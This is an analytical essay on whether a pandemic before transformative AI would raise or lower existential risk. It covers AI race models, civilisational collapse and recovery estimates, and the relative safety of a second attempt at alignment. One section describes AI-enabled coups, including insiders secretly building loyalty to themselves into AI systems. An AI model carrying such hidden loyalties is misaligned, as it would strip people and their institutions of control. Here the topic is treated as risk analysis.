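The political scientist Barry Posen argued in 2020 that pandemics favour peace because governments with sick soldiers and damaged economies are less confident of winning a war. During the Hundred Years' War, England and France repeatedly extended a truce while plague was killing their people, but large campaigns resumed in 1355. If a modern pandemic discouraged war for a few years and delayed AI by ten, rivals could be ready to fight again by the time AI became most dangerous.

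A pandemic that killed a few per cent of humanity would probably change politics modestly, and differently from country to country. If it killed 10 to 50 per cent, several years of emergency rule seem likely in most countries, because governments would have to ration food, direct workers and guard borders. Lasting dictatorship and war are much less certain. Nobody has evidence from an industrial society that lost so many people.

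### Tomasik's argument about conflict and compromise

Brian Tomasik argues in a 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that a disaster in one decade could lead to reckless AI development in the next. Disasters disrupt societies, which makes war more likely. Governments at war spend heavily on technology that might help them win, take risks to get it first, and stop cooperating with their rivals. Tomasik thinks a hostile race would lead governments to build whatever AGI they could get to work.

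Tomasik's main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, required more than 130,000 people. India's nuclear programme followed conflict with China, and Pakistan's followed its 1971 war with India. He expects that a new Cold War would speed up AGI in the same way.

By compromise, Tomasik means an arrangement in which groups with different values each get more of what they want than they would by fighting. If several countries developed AGI together, they could design it to respect many people's values, and they would have less reason to rush. He guesses that a future in which they race could be 10 to 1,000 per cent worse, a range so wide that it mostly reflects uncertainty. He thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the success of compromise depends on what people do. If compromise were certain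 to succeed or certain to fail, disasters could not affect the outcome.

In a 2015 note, Tomasik wrote that he had become less hopeful that preventing catastrophes is good under *negative utilitarianism*, the view that only reducing suffering matters, because some disasters, such as malicious uses of biotechnology, were more likely to cause extinction than he had assumed. On that view, extinction might prevent a great deal of suffering if humanity would otherwise spread it through space. He didn't withdraw his claim that disasters make conflict worse, and people who want humanity to survive can accept that claim without sharing his values.

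The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because the Manhattan Project could rely on American factories that the enemy couldn't reach, while a war could cut AI companies off from their foreign chip suppliers. This is partly why Karlin expects a war between the United States and China to delay AGI. War might therefore increase spending on AI while slowing its development.

That would only partly answer Tomasik, because a country can make slow progress and still skip safety tests. The Manhattan Project also shows that people can keep rushing after the reason for it is gone. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had concluded that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost everyone else stayed.

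### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how hostility could reduce safety even if every team understands the danger. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team whose capability minus safety level is highest.

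The last ingredient is enmity, e. If e is 0, a team would be just as pleased if a rival built safe AI as if it built safe AI itself. If e is 1, it would consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses

s = μ/(n·e)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. With μ at 0.8, it comes to:

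| Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with three teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 20% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 47% | 64% |
| 1 | 60% | 73% |

If a pandemic raised enmity between two teams from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk would more than double. But a pandemic might also force a competitor out. The risk here depends only on the number of teams multiplied by enmity, so going from three teams to two would exactly cancel a 50 per cent rise in enmity.

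A pandemic could also widen the gap between the best team and the rest, which the model represents as a larger μ. A team would then gain relatively less by cutting corners. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, raising μ from 0.8 to 1 eliminates the risk in the model.

Armstrong and colleagues find that risk tends to rise when teams learn about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Rivals who stopped sharing information might therefore be somewhat safer in this respect, although they would find it harder to check whether others were keeping an agreement.

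Nobody can measure enmity on the model's scale, and real teams often disagree about how dangerous their systems are. A team that underestimates the danger might rush even without enemies. Still, the model makes Tomasik's claim more precise: hostility is dangerous when it makes each side fear the other's victory nearly as much as a disaster, and when skimping on safety can decide who wins.

### Secrecy and permanent power

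An authoritarian government might handle AI badly even without a rival, because officials who punish bad news may not hear about a fault in time. In 1975 a reactor near Leningrad, of the same design as Chernobyl's, had a serious accident. Soviet authorities kept it secret, so operators elsewhere had little chance to learn from it before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Democracies also keep military projects secret, and AI companies withhold evidence about their models. But in a democracy, journalists, courts and opposition politicians have more power to force disclosure.

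A small group could also use AI to make its power permanent. Today's dictators need soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can refuse orders or change sides. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to do those jobs would remove this limit on a dictator's power. A head of state could demand systems loyal to one person, or people inside an AI company could secretly build in loyalty to themselves.

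A pandemic would make some of these steps easier. Suppose a country lost 30 per cent of its police, soldiers and officials. Putting AI in the empty posts might keep hospitals supplied and prevent looting, so people would have good reasons to support it. An emergency government could also suspend elections and put AI companies under its direct control. By the time people had recovered enough to object, the government might no longer need their cooperation.

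This outcome could be an existential catastrophe even if AI did exactly what its rulers intended. If most people permanently lost any say over their future, humanity would be disempowered by Sienicki and Sienicki's criterion. Alignment research alone wouldn't prevent this, and might make it easier by giving rulers more dependable systems. Preventing it would require limits on who can give AI orders, and legislatures and courts that still worked after the pandemic.

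The danger is greatest if AI can do most government work within a few years of the pandemic. If AI took decades to reach that point, citizens would have time to restore elections, although rulers would also have time to entrench themselves by ordinary means.

### Which societies a pandemic would strike

A separate argument for prevention is that man-made disasters, including pandemics, may be more likely in liberal worlds than in tightly controlled ones. A single world government could ban dangerous research and watch every laboratory, whereas many people in a free, decentralised world are unsupervised.

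Suppose that, of 100 possible versions of the coming decades, 50 are liberal and decentralised and 50 are centralised. If an enormous pandemic strikes 12 per cent of the liberal worlds (six) and 4 per cent of the centralised ones (two), preventing pandemics before AGI protects three liberal worlds for every centralised one. A larger share of the worlds that reach AGI intact are then liberal. For people who think a liberal society would use AGI better, this is an additional reason for prevention, even if disasters don't make survivors any more authoritarian.

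The effect is small in this example. Without prevention, 44 of the 92 worlds that avoid a pandemic are liberal, or about 48 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under perfect prevention. The argument is also weak for natural pandemics, and centralised governments may be worse at preventing accidents than the argument requires. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

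### Could a disaster improve politics?

Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk also lists ways disasters might help, though he opposes causing or allowing them. People who had suffered might care more about suffering in the future. If technology developed more slowly, people might have more time to think about its risks, though a richer world has more people free to do so. He also mentions the disputed theory that plentiful oil and minerals encourage dictatorship. If it is right, a society rebuilding with fewer of these resources might be more democratic.

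He gives more attention to the idea that a common enemy brings rivals together. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, researchers divided boys at a summer camp into two groups, which became hostile to each other. The boys began to cooperate when they faced problems that neither group could solve alone. On a larger scale, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to eradicate smallpox.

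Covid-19 is a less encouraging example. Countries competed for vaccines and protective equipment, and the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, without the United States. A common enemy would make AI safer only if governments saw the disease as that enemy instead of blaming one another for it, and if their cooperation extended to AI, where each country can hope to gain by getting ahead. A treaty that let inspectors into biological laboratories might help by giving governments experience with intrusive checks. Tomasik thinks that conflict usually leads to more conflict, although he notes that the Second World War also led to the United Nations.

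Another possible benefit is that strong states could enforce limits on AI. A government that already controlled electricity and imports could shut down an unauthorised data centre without waiting for a court. But there might be nobody who could stop the government's own projects, so its rulers would have to want limits that applied to those too, and other countries would need a way to check compliance. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

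Finally, a pandemic might leave one country so far ahead in AI that it no longer had to race. Its companies could delay a dangerous model without fear that a competitor would launch one first. This would lower the risk only if the country knew its lead was secure and spent the extra time on testing, and if its rivals accepted being behind. They might instead attack before the leader's AI made resistance impossible. Even if the country avoided an AI accident, a government with no outside check could still take away everyone else's say over the future.

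## Whether civilisation would recover from a collapse

If industrial civilisation broke down, AI development would stop. The effect on existential risk would depend heavily on r, the chance that people rebuild far enough to attempt advanced AI again.

Estimates of the chance of recovery are hard to compare because researchers mean different things by collapse. Roman's *Theories and Models* explains that the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines it as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. The fall of the western Roman Empire fits that definition, although most people went on farming and smiths went on working iron. The collapse of an industrial civilisation would be a far greater loss than Rome's.

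Recovery has no agreed meaning either. Sienicki and Sienicki note that it needn't recreate today's institutions and technologies, and that it could remain possible even if a society's capacities stayed reduced for centuries. For r, though, recovery must include powerful computers, because nobody can attempt advanced AI without them.

### How many deaths would cause a collapse

Medieval Europe kept its technology after the Black Death. *existential risk and future of humanity* (2020), an extract from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, cites this as a reason to think civilisation would probably survive similar disasters. Central Mexico lost most of its people, an even larger share than Europe, to disease, war and forced labour in the century after the Spanish arrived in 1519. The Aztec state fell, but the survivors still grew maize and practised many of their old crafts.

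Both populations were mostly farmers who could feed themselves. A modern city depends on deliveries, pumped water and electricity, and each of these depends on the others. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* that one expert told her some researchers expect the world economy to collapse if 40 per cent of people die or stop working. She couldn't find a written source for the figure.

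If the threshold is even roughly right, workers staying at home could contribute to a collapse as much as workers dying. A pandemic that killed 10 per cent of workers and kept another 30 per cent at home would reach the threshold. But most of the absent workers would return within months, and engineers can restart a power grid that has shut down, so a collapse of this kind might well be brief.

Rodriguez asked experts whether civilisation would collapse if a pandemic killed half of humanity but left buildings and roads intact. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, and several researchers at Princeton University think that many deaths, or fewer, would probably cause a collapse, because modern systems gain efficiency by keeping little in reserve. Most of the other experts thought some regions might lose essential services for a while but a worldwide failure was exceedingly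 unlikely. Rodriguez agrees, since four billion people would still be alive to keep things running.

The world had about four billion people in 1974, when it already had nuclear power stations and microprocessors, so an industrial economy doesn't need eight billion people. But a larger economy that lost half its workers might still break down because, unlike the workers of 1974, the survivors might not be trained for the jobs that needed doing.

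Rodriguez also counts an event as a collapse only if nearly all the world's food, water, power, transport, communications and government fail together for more than six months. If Europe and East Asia lost power but Brazil and Australia kept it, that wouldn't count, even though the world might be unable to make advanced chips for decades.

A pandemic that killed 90 per cent of people would leave about 800 million survivors. North America, western Europe and Japan together had fewer people than that in 1970 and ran advanced industries, but their workers lived near their factories and traded with the rest of the world, while survivors of a pandemic would be scattered. Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that even 99 per cent mortality would probably not cause a collapse, because machines and knowledge would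 remain. That seems too optimistic, because roughly the population of Germany would be spread across every inhabited continent.

The chance of collapse, c, therefore seems well below 1 per cent for a pandemic that kills a few per cent of humanity, and perhaps 1 or 2 per cent at 10 per cent mortality. At 50 per cent mortality, 10 to 20 per cent seems reasonable, given that some well-informed people expect a collapse. At 90 per cent mortality, collapse is more likely than not. These figures are judgements.

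### Whether enough people would survive

Rodriguez thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely even if the loss of half of humanity did cause a collapse. Billions of people could live at first on food in shops and warehouses. Many would die fighting over supplies, but the remaining food could keep a smaller number alive for one to ten years, which she calls the grace period. During that time people could learn to farm, and she expects several tens of millions to survive indefinitely.

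Some survivors would already know how to grow their own food, since between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest still had land, seeds and tools, at least 50 million could feed themselves. People without those skills might fare much worse. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic in the 1840s, in a region where Inuit hunters knew how to live.

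A population can recover from very small numbers. Rodriguez estimates that it needs at least 100 to 1,000 people for enough genetic diversity, and falling below that minimum would make extinction more likely but not certain. She cites research tracing some 10 million Ashkenazi Jews to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the population falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people.

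To test this, she imagines 8 million survivors living in separate groups, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out:

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The risk is high only if very large groups are almost certain to die out, which Rodriguez finds implausible. However, the calculation assumes that one group's fate doesn't affect another's. If something such as a recurring disease had a 5 per cent chance of killing all the groups, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 per cent, however many groups there were. Rodriguez also worries that survivors might avoid one another for fear of infection, leaving some groups too small to last. Both dangers are greater after a pandemic than after most other disasters.

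### Estimates of the chance of recovery

MacAskill puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95 per cent, even if 99.9 per cent of people died. A Happier World cites Hiroshima as an example of resilience. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in 1945 and damaged 90 per cent of the buildings, but within days a bank had reopened and some trains were running, and the city regained its population within about a decade. However, Hiroshima could get food, workers and materials from the rest of Japan, and no such help would be available after a global collapse. The city of Rome, whose empire did collapse, took about 1,400 years to exceed its ancient population.

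In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez estimated how long recovery would take if survivors had lost both industry and farming. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so she expected it to return quickly. The industrial revolution happened only once, so it is hard to know how much it depended on luck. Her central guess was that farming societies would take 10,000 years on average to industrialise if history ran again, and her pessimistic guess was 90,000.

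She then estimated how much faster a second attempt would go:

| What would be different | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but many leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books and surviving objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Inherited institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

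Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times faster, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years on her central guess and 1,000 to 33,000 on her pessimistic one. If only natural extinction could prevent recovery, and its chance were one in 870,000 per year, the chance of recovery would be between 97 and 99.99 per cent.

Rodriguez considered the largest effect in the table, that of inherited institutions and values, the most speculative. If they made no difference, her central estimate would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years. A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats recovery as certain given enough time. Rodriguez has since labelled the draft outdated and now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

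The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that even people reduced to hunting might return to today's level within about twenty thousand years. At the extinction rate Rodriguez used, the risk of natural extinction over that period would be only about 2 per cent. So the length of the delay matters much less than whether something could permanently block recovery.

Whether civilisation would recover from a collapse depends partly on how much of history was luck. The philosopher Karim Jebari asks which developments would recur if history ran again. In a 2015 essay for Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead reports that historians disagree. David Christian thinks people were bound to discover how to use fossil fuels eventually, and points out that societies in four largely separate parts of the world developed along similar lines. Joel Mokyr thinks the industrial revolution needed an unusual scientific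 culture that arose in Europe, and that without it nobody would have invented computers or antibiotics.

Mokyr's view is less worrying for a second attempt at industrialisation than for the first. Survivors would know that experiments work and that electric motors are possible, which nobody knew in 1600. But they would still need a society that paid people to experiment, and knowing that science works doesn't guarantee one.

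Beckstead thinks recovery is significantly more likely than not, but is much less confident than MacAskill. He compares civilisation to a sapling whose gardener doesn't understand how trees grow. The gardener has seen it survive mild weather but can't be sure that it would still become a great redwood after losing 40 per cent of its branches. The Black Death came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it couldn't have interrupted that progress. The world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed about 5 per cent of humanity or less.

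He also describes how progress might stop. Science depends on experienced researchers teaching skills they can't fully write down, and on institutions that support the work. If a disaster hit the few regions that do most of the world's innovative research, progress could stall for decades or return to a pre-industrial pace. A second disaster could strike during the stall, or an authoritarian government could take permanent control.

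Other researchers focus more on what a collapse would be like, or what would follow it. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp expects a modern global collapse to be longer and worse than earlier ones, but also argues that ordinary people often fared better in past collapses than the richest 1 per cent. Farmers who no longer paid taxes to an empire might well have eaten better, but most people in modern cities have no farm to live from.

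Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for the research collection *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but possible. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's. Such a trajectory change would be possible even if r were very high.

### Coal, oil and metals

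The first industrial societies used coal and oil that were easy to reach, and people have since burned much of that fuel. A Happier World warns that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without accessible coal. Expensive energy might even stop them from industrialising, because if the economy grew no faster than the population, people would stay poor and have little left over to invest in machines.

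A pandemic in the next few decades would probably strike before fossil fuels were depleted enough to prevent recovery. The world now mines more coal in a day than Britain mined in all of 1800, and open-pit mines that were working before the pandemic would still have coal near the surface. Survivors could also use charcoal, which some Brazilian steelmakers still use, and get power from rivers and wind. Oil would be harder to replace, because most remaining wells need advanced equipment, but vehicles can run on alcohol or on gas from burning wood, as many did in Europe during the Second World War. 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025) includes an interview with Dartnell about how a society could recover without much coal or oil.

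Metals would be easier to find than they were the first time. Miners have used up many of the richest ores, but much of the metal is now in cars, cables and buildings. If a pandemic killed 90 per cent of people and destroyed nothing, there would be ten times as much of this metal per person. A nuclear war would scatter or contaminate some of it and perhaps block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. In these respects, survivors of a pandemic would have a considerably better chance of rebuilding than survivors of a nuclear war.

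Phosphorus is a more distant concern. Crops need it, and much of what farmers spread on fields washes into rivers and the sea. Survivors could use crushed bones on a small scale, and large phosphorus deposits remain, but a long series of collapses and recoveries could exhaust those deposits.

A commenter on the forum essay *fruit picking as an existential risk* argues that using up easily available resources mainly affects whether civilisation recovers, not how well things go afterwards. Treating depletion as a reduction in r therefore captures most of its effect.

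### Skills, climate and disease

The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and a pandemic wouldn't destroy them. Books kept in dry places could preserve germ theory, crop rotation and basic physics for centuries. They are much less useful for preserving skills that people learn by working beside an expert, including most of those needed to run a chip factory.

Small populations can also lose skills. On the Torres Islands in the Pacific, people forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, so they couldn't easily leave. Europeans largely lost the ability to make Roman concrete for more than a thousand years, even though the Pantheon, which was built with it, was still standing. Modern survivors should do better because they would have detailed written instructions that many people could read, which neither group had.

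*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models repeated collapse and recovery. It treats the share of knowledge, technology and resources that survives, and the delay before rebuilding, as things people can improve in advance, for example by storing "recovery kits" of essential knowledge. The paper warns that survivors might not know the stores existed, or might need a long time to understand them. Dartnell puts more weight on limiting how far a society regresses in the first place. Keeping one region's power stations and technical colleges open would probably help recovery more than any archive.

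Climate is a smaller obstacle after a pandemic than after a nuclear war. The climate has warmed over the past century but still supports farming on every inhabited continent, and emissions would fall sharply if industry stopped. The disease itself could be a lasting problem. If it kept killing people wherever they crowded together, survivors might avoid the towns they needed for trade and specialised work, at least until they became resistant or developed a vaccine.

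### A value for r

Given these obstacles, a reasonable estimate of r after a pandemic is about 0.9, though anything from 0.75 to 0.98 is defensible. MacAskill's figure is at the top of that range or above it. The lower values allow for Beckstead's point that nobody understands progress well enough to be sure it would resume.

Recovery time depends on how complex the society was, how much it lost and what level it has to regain, according to *How long until recovery after collapse?*, a research review. The review divides development into three stages, starting with the change from hunting and gathering to early farming. Survivors of a pandemic would almost certainly keep farming, so they could skip that stage. If some region kept books, engineers and a little electricity, recovery within several decades to a few centuries seems plausible. If nobody did, it could take thousands of years. South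 Korea went from poverty to advanced manufacturing in about forty years, but it could buy machines from richer countries and sell goods to them.

The uncertainty about r, the chance of recovery, matters more when c, the chance of collapse, is higher. At c = 0.15, a plausible value for 50 per cent mortality, the chance of a collapse without recovery is 0.3 per cent if r is 0.98 and 3.75 per cent if r is 0.75. At c = 0.01, that chance is at most 0.25 per cent for the same values of r.

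### Why recovery might not be enough

A society that regained today's technology would face today's dangers again. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, by Effective Altruism Forum user Arepo, argues that researchers should therefore estimate the chance of eventually reaching lasting safety, possibly after several collapses, rather than the chance of a single recovery.

Arepo proposes three *Markov chains*, models that consist of states and the probabilities of moving between them. After a catastrophe, people may first struggle to survive. Civilisation can then be preindustrial, industrial, or in the time of perils. From there it can fall back to an earlier state, go extinct, or become multiplanetary, with at least two settlements that could each continue alone. In the last state, which Arepo treats as safe, civilisation is interstellar, with self-sustaining colonies around at least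 two stars.

In the *cyclical model*, every civilisation at the same level of technology has the same prospects, however many came before it. Suppose that a civilisation in the time of perils has a 60 per cent chance of reaching safety, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 20 per cent chance of collapse, and that 90 per cent of collapses end in recovery. Its chance of eventually reaching safety, counting attempts after a recovery, is 0.6/(1 − 0.2 × 0.9), or about 73 per cent. Just after a collapse, the chance is 90 per cent of that, or about 66 per cent. In this model, the only lasting harm from a collapse is the risk that civilisation never recovers.

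In the *decay model*, the probabilities change with each catastrophe. Later societies might have less coal and phosphorus, although the first rebuilt one might be more cautious about dangerous technology. If a rebuilt society in the example had only a 59 per cent chance of eventual success, today's chance would be about 71 per cent and the chance just after a collapse about 53 per cent. The collapse would then lower the chance of success by 18 percentage points instead of 7. An early estimate by Arepo, published with a warning not to take it too seriously, implies a much larger loss. Arepo puts civilisation's chance of becoming interstellar at 52 per cent from its present state and 23 per cent from a preindustrial one, which would make a return to preindustrial life more than half as bad as extinction.

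If the prospects of recovery decline quickly because resources run out, the number of attempts to rebuild matters more than how long each one takes. Saving resources for later societies could then do more good than speeding up recovery, and nuclear war would be worse than a pandemic with the same death toll because it destroys more of what later societies could use.

The *perils-focused model* divides the time of perils into years of progress, so that it can include setbacks too small to count as a collapse. Arepo illustrates it with an economic depression that sets civilisation back ten years. The calculation has three steps:

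- Each year carries a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe that sends civilisation back to an earlier state. Ten extra years add about 10 × 0.2, or 2 per cent.
- The chance of becoming multiplanetary before any such catastrophe therefore falls by about 2 per cent. If it was close to 100 per cent, that is about 2 percentage points.
- A catastrophe lowers the chance of eventual success by 20 per cent. The depression therefore costs 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.4 per cent of the future's expected value.

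Arepo chose these numbers only to show the rough scale. A pandemic that delayed progress by ten years would do the same harm even if civilisation never came close to collapse, provided the yearly risk stayed the same. If the pandemic made war more likely, the harm would be greater.

Arepo lists ten limits of the models, roughly in order of importance. The models mainly track technological progress, so they can miss changes such as a lasting world dictatorship or unusually successful work on AI safety. They leave out changes in people's values and wellbeing after a catastrophe. They also include little history, such as how long the previous civilisation lasted, how much time passed before the next one, or whether survivors inherited nuclear weapons. Some of the states are hard to define, and an interstellar civilisation might not be safe.

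The models' remaining limits are mostly technical. They suit people who want to maximise expected value, and they ignore any value lost through delay alone. They leave open how much people should learn from repeated failures, and they treat some very unlikely changes as impossible. They also represent AI crudely. Arepo chose this partly on purpose, because other researchers have studied AI in more detail and because it might prove harder to build, or less transformative, than many people expect.

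The models' crudeness is a serious weakness when considering a pandemic in the next few years. In them, civilisation becomes safer by settling other planets, which would probably take many decades. Transformative AI could arrive long before then and either end the time of perils or itself cause the catastrophe, so the yearly risk might change abruptly.

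## Whether a second attempt at advanced AI would be safer than the first

If civilisation recovered from a collapse, a later society would eventually try to build advanced AI. The chance that its attempt would end in existential catastrophe (p2) could be higher or lower than the chance for the present attempt (p0). A collapse would lower existential risk only if p2 were lower than p0 by enough to outweigh the chance that civilisation never recovers.

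### MacAskill's Sisyphus risk

MacAskill is confident that humanity would recover even from a catastrophe that killed almost everyone, but he argues that it could still do lasting damage. Humanity might survive the creation of superintelligence, suffer a setback that destroyed the technology, and then have to face the same dangers again. Without this extra danger, such a catastrophe would seem far less important for the long-run future than extinction. He names the danger after Sisyphus, who had to keep pushing the same boulder up a hill, though MacAskill doesn't expect the setbacks to go on forever.

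Let p be the risk in the first run and q the chance of a catastrophic setback among worlds that get through it. The total risk is then

p + (1 − p)·q·p2

The term after the plus sign is the Sisyphus risk, the probability that humanity survives the first run, suffers a setback, and fails in the rerun. In one of MacAskill's examples, p is 5 per cent, q is 10 per cent and p2 is 20 per cent. The Sisyphus risk is then 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2 percentage points, which is 40 per cent as large as the original risk from AI.

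There could be more than one setback. If every run has the same p and the same q, the eventual risk E satisfies E = p + (1 − p)·q·E, so

E = p / [1 − (1 − p)·q]

If p is 10 per cent, E is about 11 per cent when q is 10 per cent and about 18 per cent when q is 50 per cent. Repeated setbacks therefore raise E substantially only if they are common.

MacAskill argues that pandemics could remain a threat after superintelligence, even though it could presumably prevent them. His reasons are that several rival governments or companies might control superintelligence, that AI could make dangerous pathogens easier to create, and that protecting everyone could take decades. However, robots don't catch diseases or need farms, and a small number of machines could preserve the skills of every profession. Once robots can do most essential work, the chance of a pandemic causing a setback may be much lower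 than MacAskill's 10 per cent.

### A collapse before transformative AI

MacAskill considers setbacks that happen after humanity has survived one attempt at advanced AI and that lead to another. In his formula, the additional attempt can never reduce the total risk. A pandemic before transformative AI would instead replace the first attempt with a later one, which could be safer or more dangerous.

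If the risk is 5 per cent for the first run and 20 per cent for the rerun, as in his figures, and the chance of recovery, r, is 95 per cent, then the chance of success after a collapse is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent. The collapse would therefore raise existential risk from 5 to 24 per cent. But if the first run carried a 50 per cent risk, the same collapse would reduce existential risk to 24 per cent. A setback after superintelligence would still raise the total risk, from 50 to 51 per cent.

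The break-even value of p2 follows from comparing the chances of success. Without a collapse, humanity succeeds with probability 1 − p0. After a collapse, it succeeds with probability r·(1 − p2). These are equal when

p2 = 1 − (1 − p0)/r

A collapse lowers existential risk only if p2 is below this value:

| First-run risk (p0) | Break-even p2 if r = 75% | r = 90% | r = 95% | r = 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
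| 5% | Impossible | Impossible | 0% | 3.1% |
| 10% | Impossible | 0% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| 20% | Impossible | 11.1% | 15.8% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 47.4% | 49.0% |
| 90% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% |

"Impossible" means that even a perfectly safe second attempt wouldn't make up for the chance of never recovering. If r is about 90 per cent, as suggested earlier, this holds for any estimate of first-run risk below 10 per cent.

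The condition is easier to meet for people who are pessimistic about the first run. If civilisation never recovers, humanity loses the chance of success it had in that run, and pessimists think that chance was small. If the probability of recovery, r, is 95 per cent, someone who puts the first run's risk, p0, at 10 per cent needs the second run to be about half as risky. Someone who puts p0 at 20 per cent needs the second run to be about a fifth less risky, and someone who puts it at 50 per cent needs it to be only about a twentieth less risky.

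But the reason for someone's pessimism matters. People who expect disaster because today's companies are racing one another can hope that a later society would be more careful. If they instead expect it because they think alignment is extraordinarily hard, they should expect the later society to find it just as hard, so their p2 is nearly as high as their p0.

### Chance or fixed difficulty

Imagine a fair coin and another coin that has either two heads or two tails, though nobody knows which. Before the first toss, the chance of heads is 50 per cent for both. If each coin lands heads once, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50 per cent for the fair coin but 100 per cent for the other.

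Perhaps alignment methods like today's will work on superintelligence if developers have enough data, or perhaps they can't work at all. In either case, any society that tried them would get the same result. But success might instead depend on accidents, such as who runs the leading company or whether a frightening failure happens early enough to serve as a warning. A second attempt could then turn out differently from the first.

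Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, draws a related distinction between risk and uncertainty in estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Using a model with several layers of protection, any of which might save us, he argues that someone with no idea which layers will hold should give disaster a higher probability than first seems right, because of how the layers are related. The layers could also be related across attempts, since a layer that fails in the first attempt because it can never work will also fail in the second.

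The difference matters for MacAskill's argument because the setbacks he considers happen after humanity has succeeded once. If the difficulty is fixed, that success shows that alignment is achievable, and the rerun carries much less risk from misaligned AI. Most people's beliefs fall somewhere in between. Suppose you think the risk is either 5 per cent on every attempt or 35 per cent on every attempt, with both equally likely. Your estimate for the first run is 20 per cent. After one success the lower figure becomes more likely, and your estimate for the rerun falls to about 17 per cent.

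One could reply that the same reasoning makes today's alignment research look less valuable. If alignment is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail whatever anyone does, research can't change much now either. The cases worth acting on are those where people's choices affect the outcome, and in those a later society could fail where an earlier one succeeded.

If the collapse comes before transformative AI, nobody has yet seen how an attempt at alignment turns out. A 20 per cent risk for the first attempt is therefore also the natural starting estimate for an attempt after the collapse, whether or not the outcome of one attempt would be evidence about the next. If r, the chance of recovery, is 95 per cent, total risk after the collapse would be 24 per cent in both cases.

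The fixed difficulty of making superintelligence safe limits how much a better society could reduce the risk. Suppose someone's p0 of 50 per cent consists of a 40 per cent chance that no society could make superintelligence safe and 10 percentage points for avoidable mistakes. The later society would have to eliminate about a quarter of the avoidable risk to reach the break-even value of 47.4 per cent. Eliminating all of it would lower the total to 40 per cent. The risk could fall further only if that society recognised that the problem was unsolvable and never built superintelligence, which would require a worldwide ban that held indefinitely.

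Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are more like the fair coin, since surviving them for one decade doesn't show that people will survive the next. Both p0 and p2 include these dangers. A rebuilt society would face them again until it found some lasting protection, and it might take longer to find it than the society before it.

### What later researchers would inherit

MacAskill thinks most knowledge about alignment would probably disappear in a collapse unless people made a special effort to save it. Nearly all of it is digital. Ordinary solid-state drives may start losing data after a few years without power, because they store it as electric charge, which leaks away. Hard drives keep data for longer, but their moving parts wear out or seize up. Even a perfectly preserved AI model would be useless without working chips and the right software, and some machines won't run unless they can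 contact a licence server.

Some archives should last much longer. GitHub, a company that hosts computer code, has stored a large collection of it in the Arctic on film intended to last 500 to 1,000 years. More experimental methods use quartz glass or DNA, but reading them requires equipment survivors probably wouldn't have.

Alignment research might survive a collapse because digital files are very easy to copy. All the important papers would fit on a memory stick, and people could keep moving them to new devices as the old ones failed. If a thousand people each kept a copy, and each copy had a 1 per cent chance of lasting until someone could read it again, the chance that at least one survived would be above 99.99 per cent. This assumes that the copies fail independently, which they might not. If nobody could make a new storage device for a century, almost all of them could fail for the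 same reason.

A rebuilt society would also have strong reasons to look for old records. Historians would want to study a more advanced civilisation that had vanished, and investors could profit from learning which technologies had been profitable before. By the time anyone was close to building advanced AI again, engineers could probably read many damaged drives that earlier generations could not. A short book could explain most of the central ideas behind today's AI, although putting them into practice would take a lot of work.

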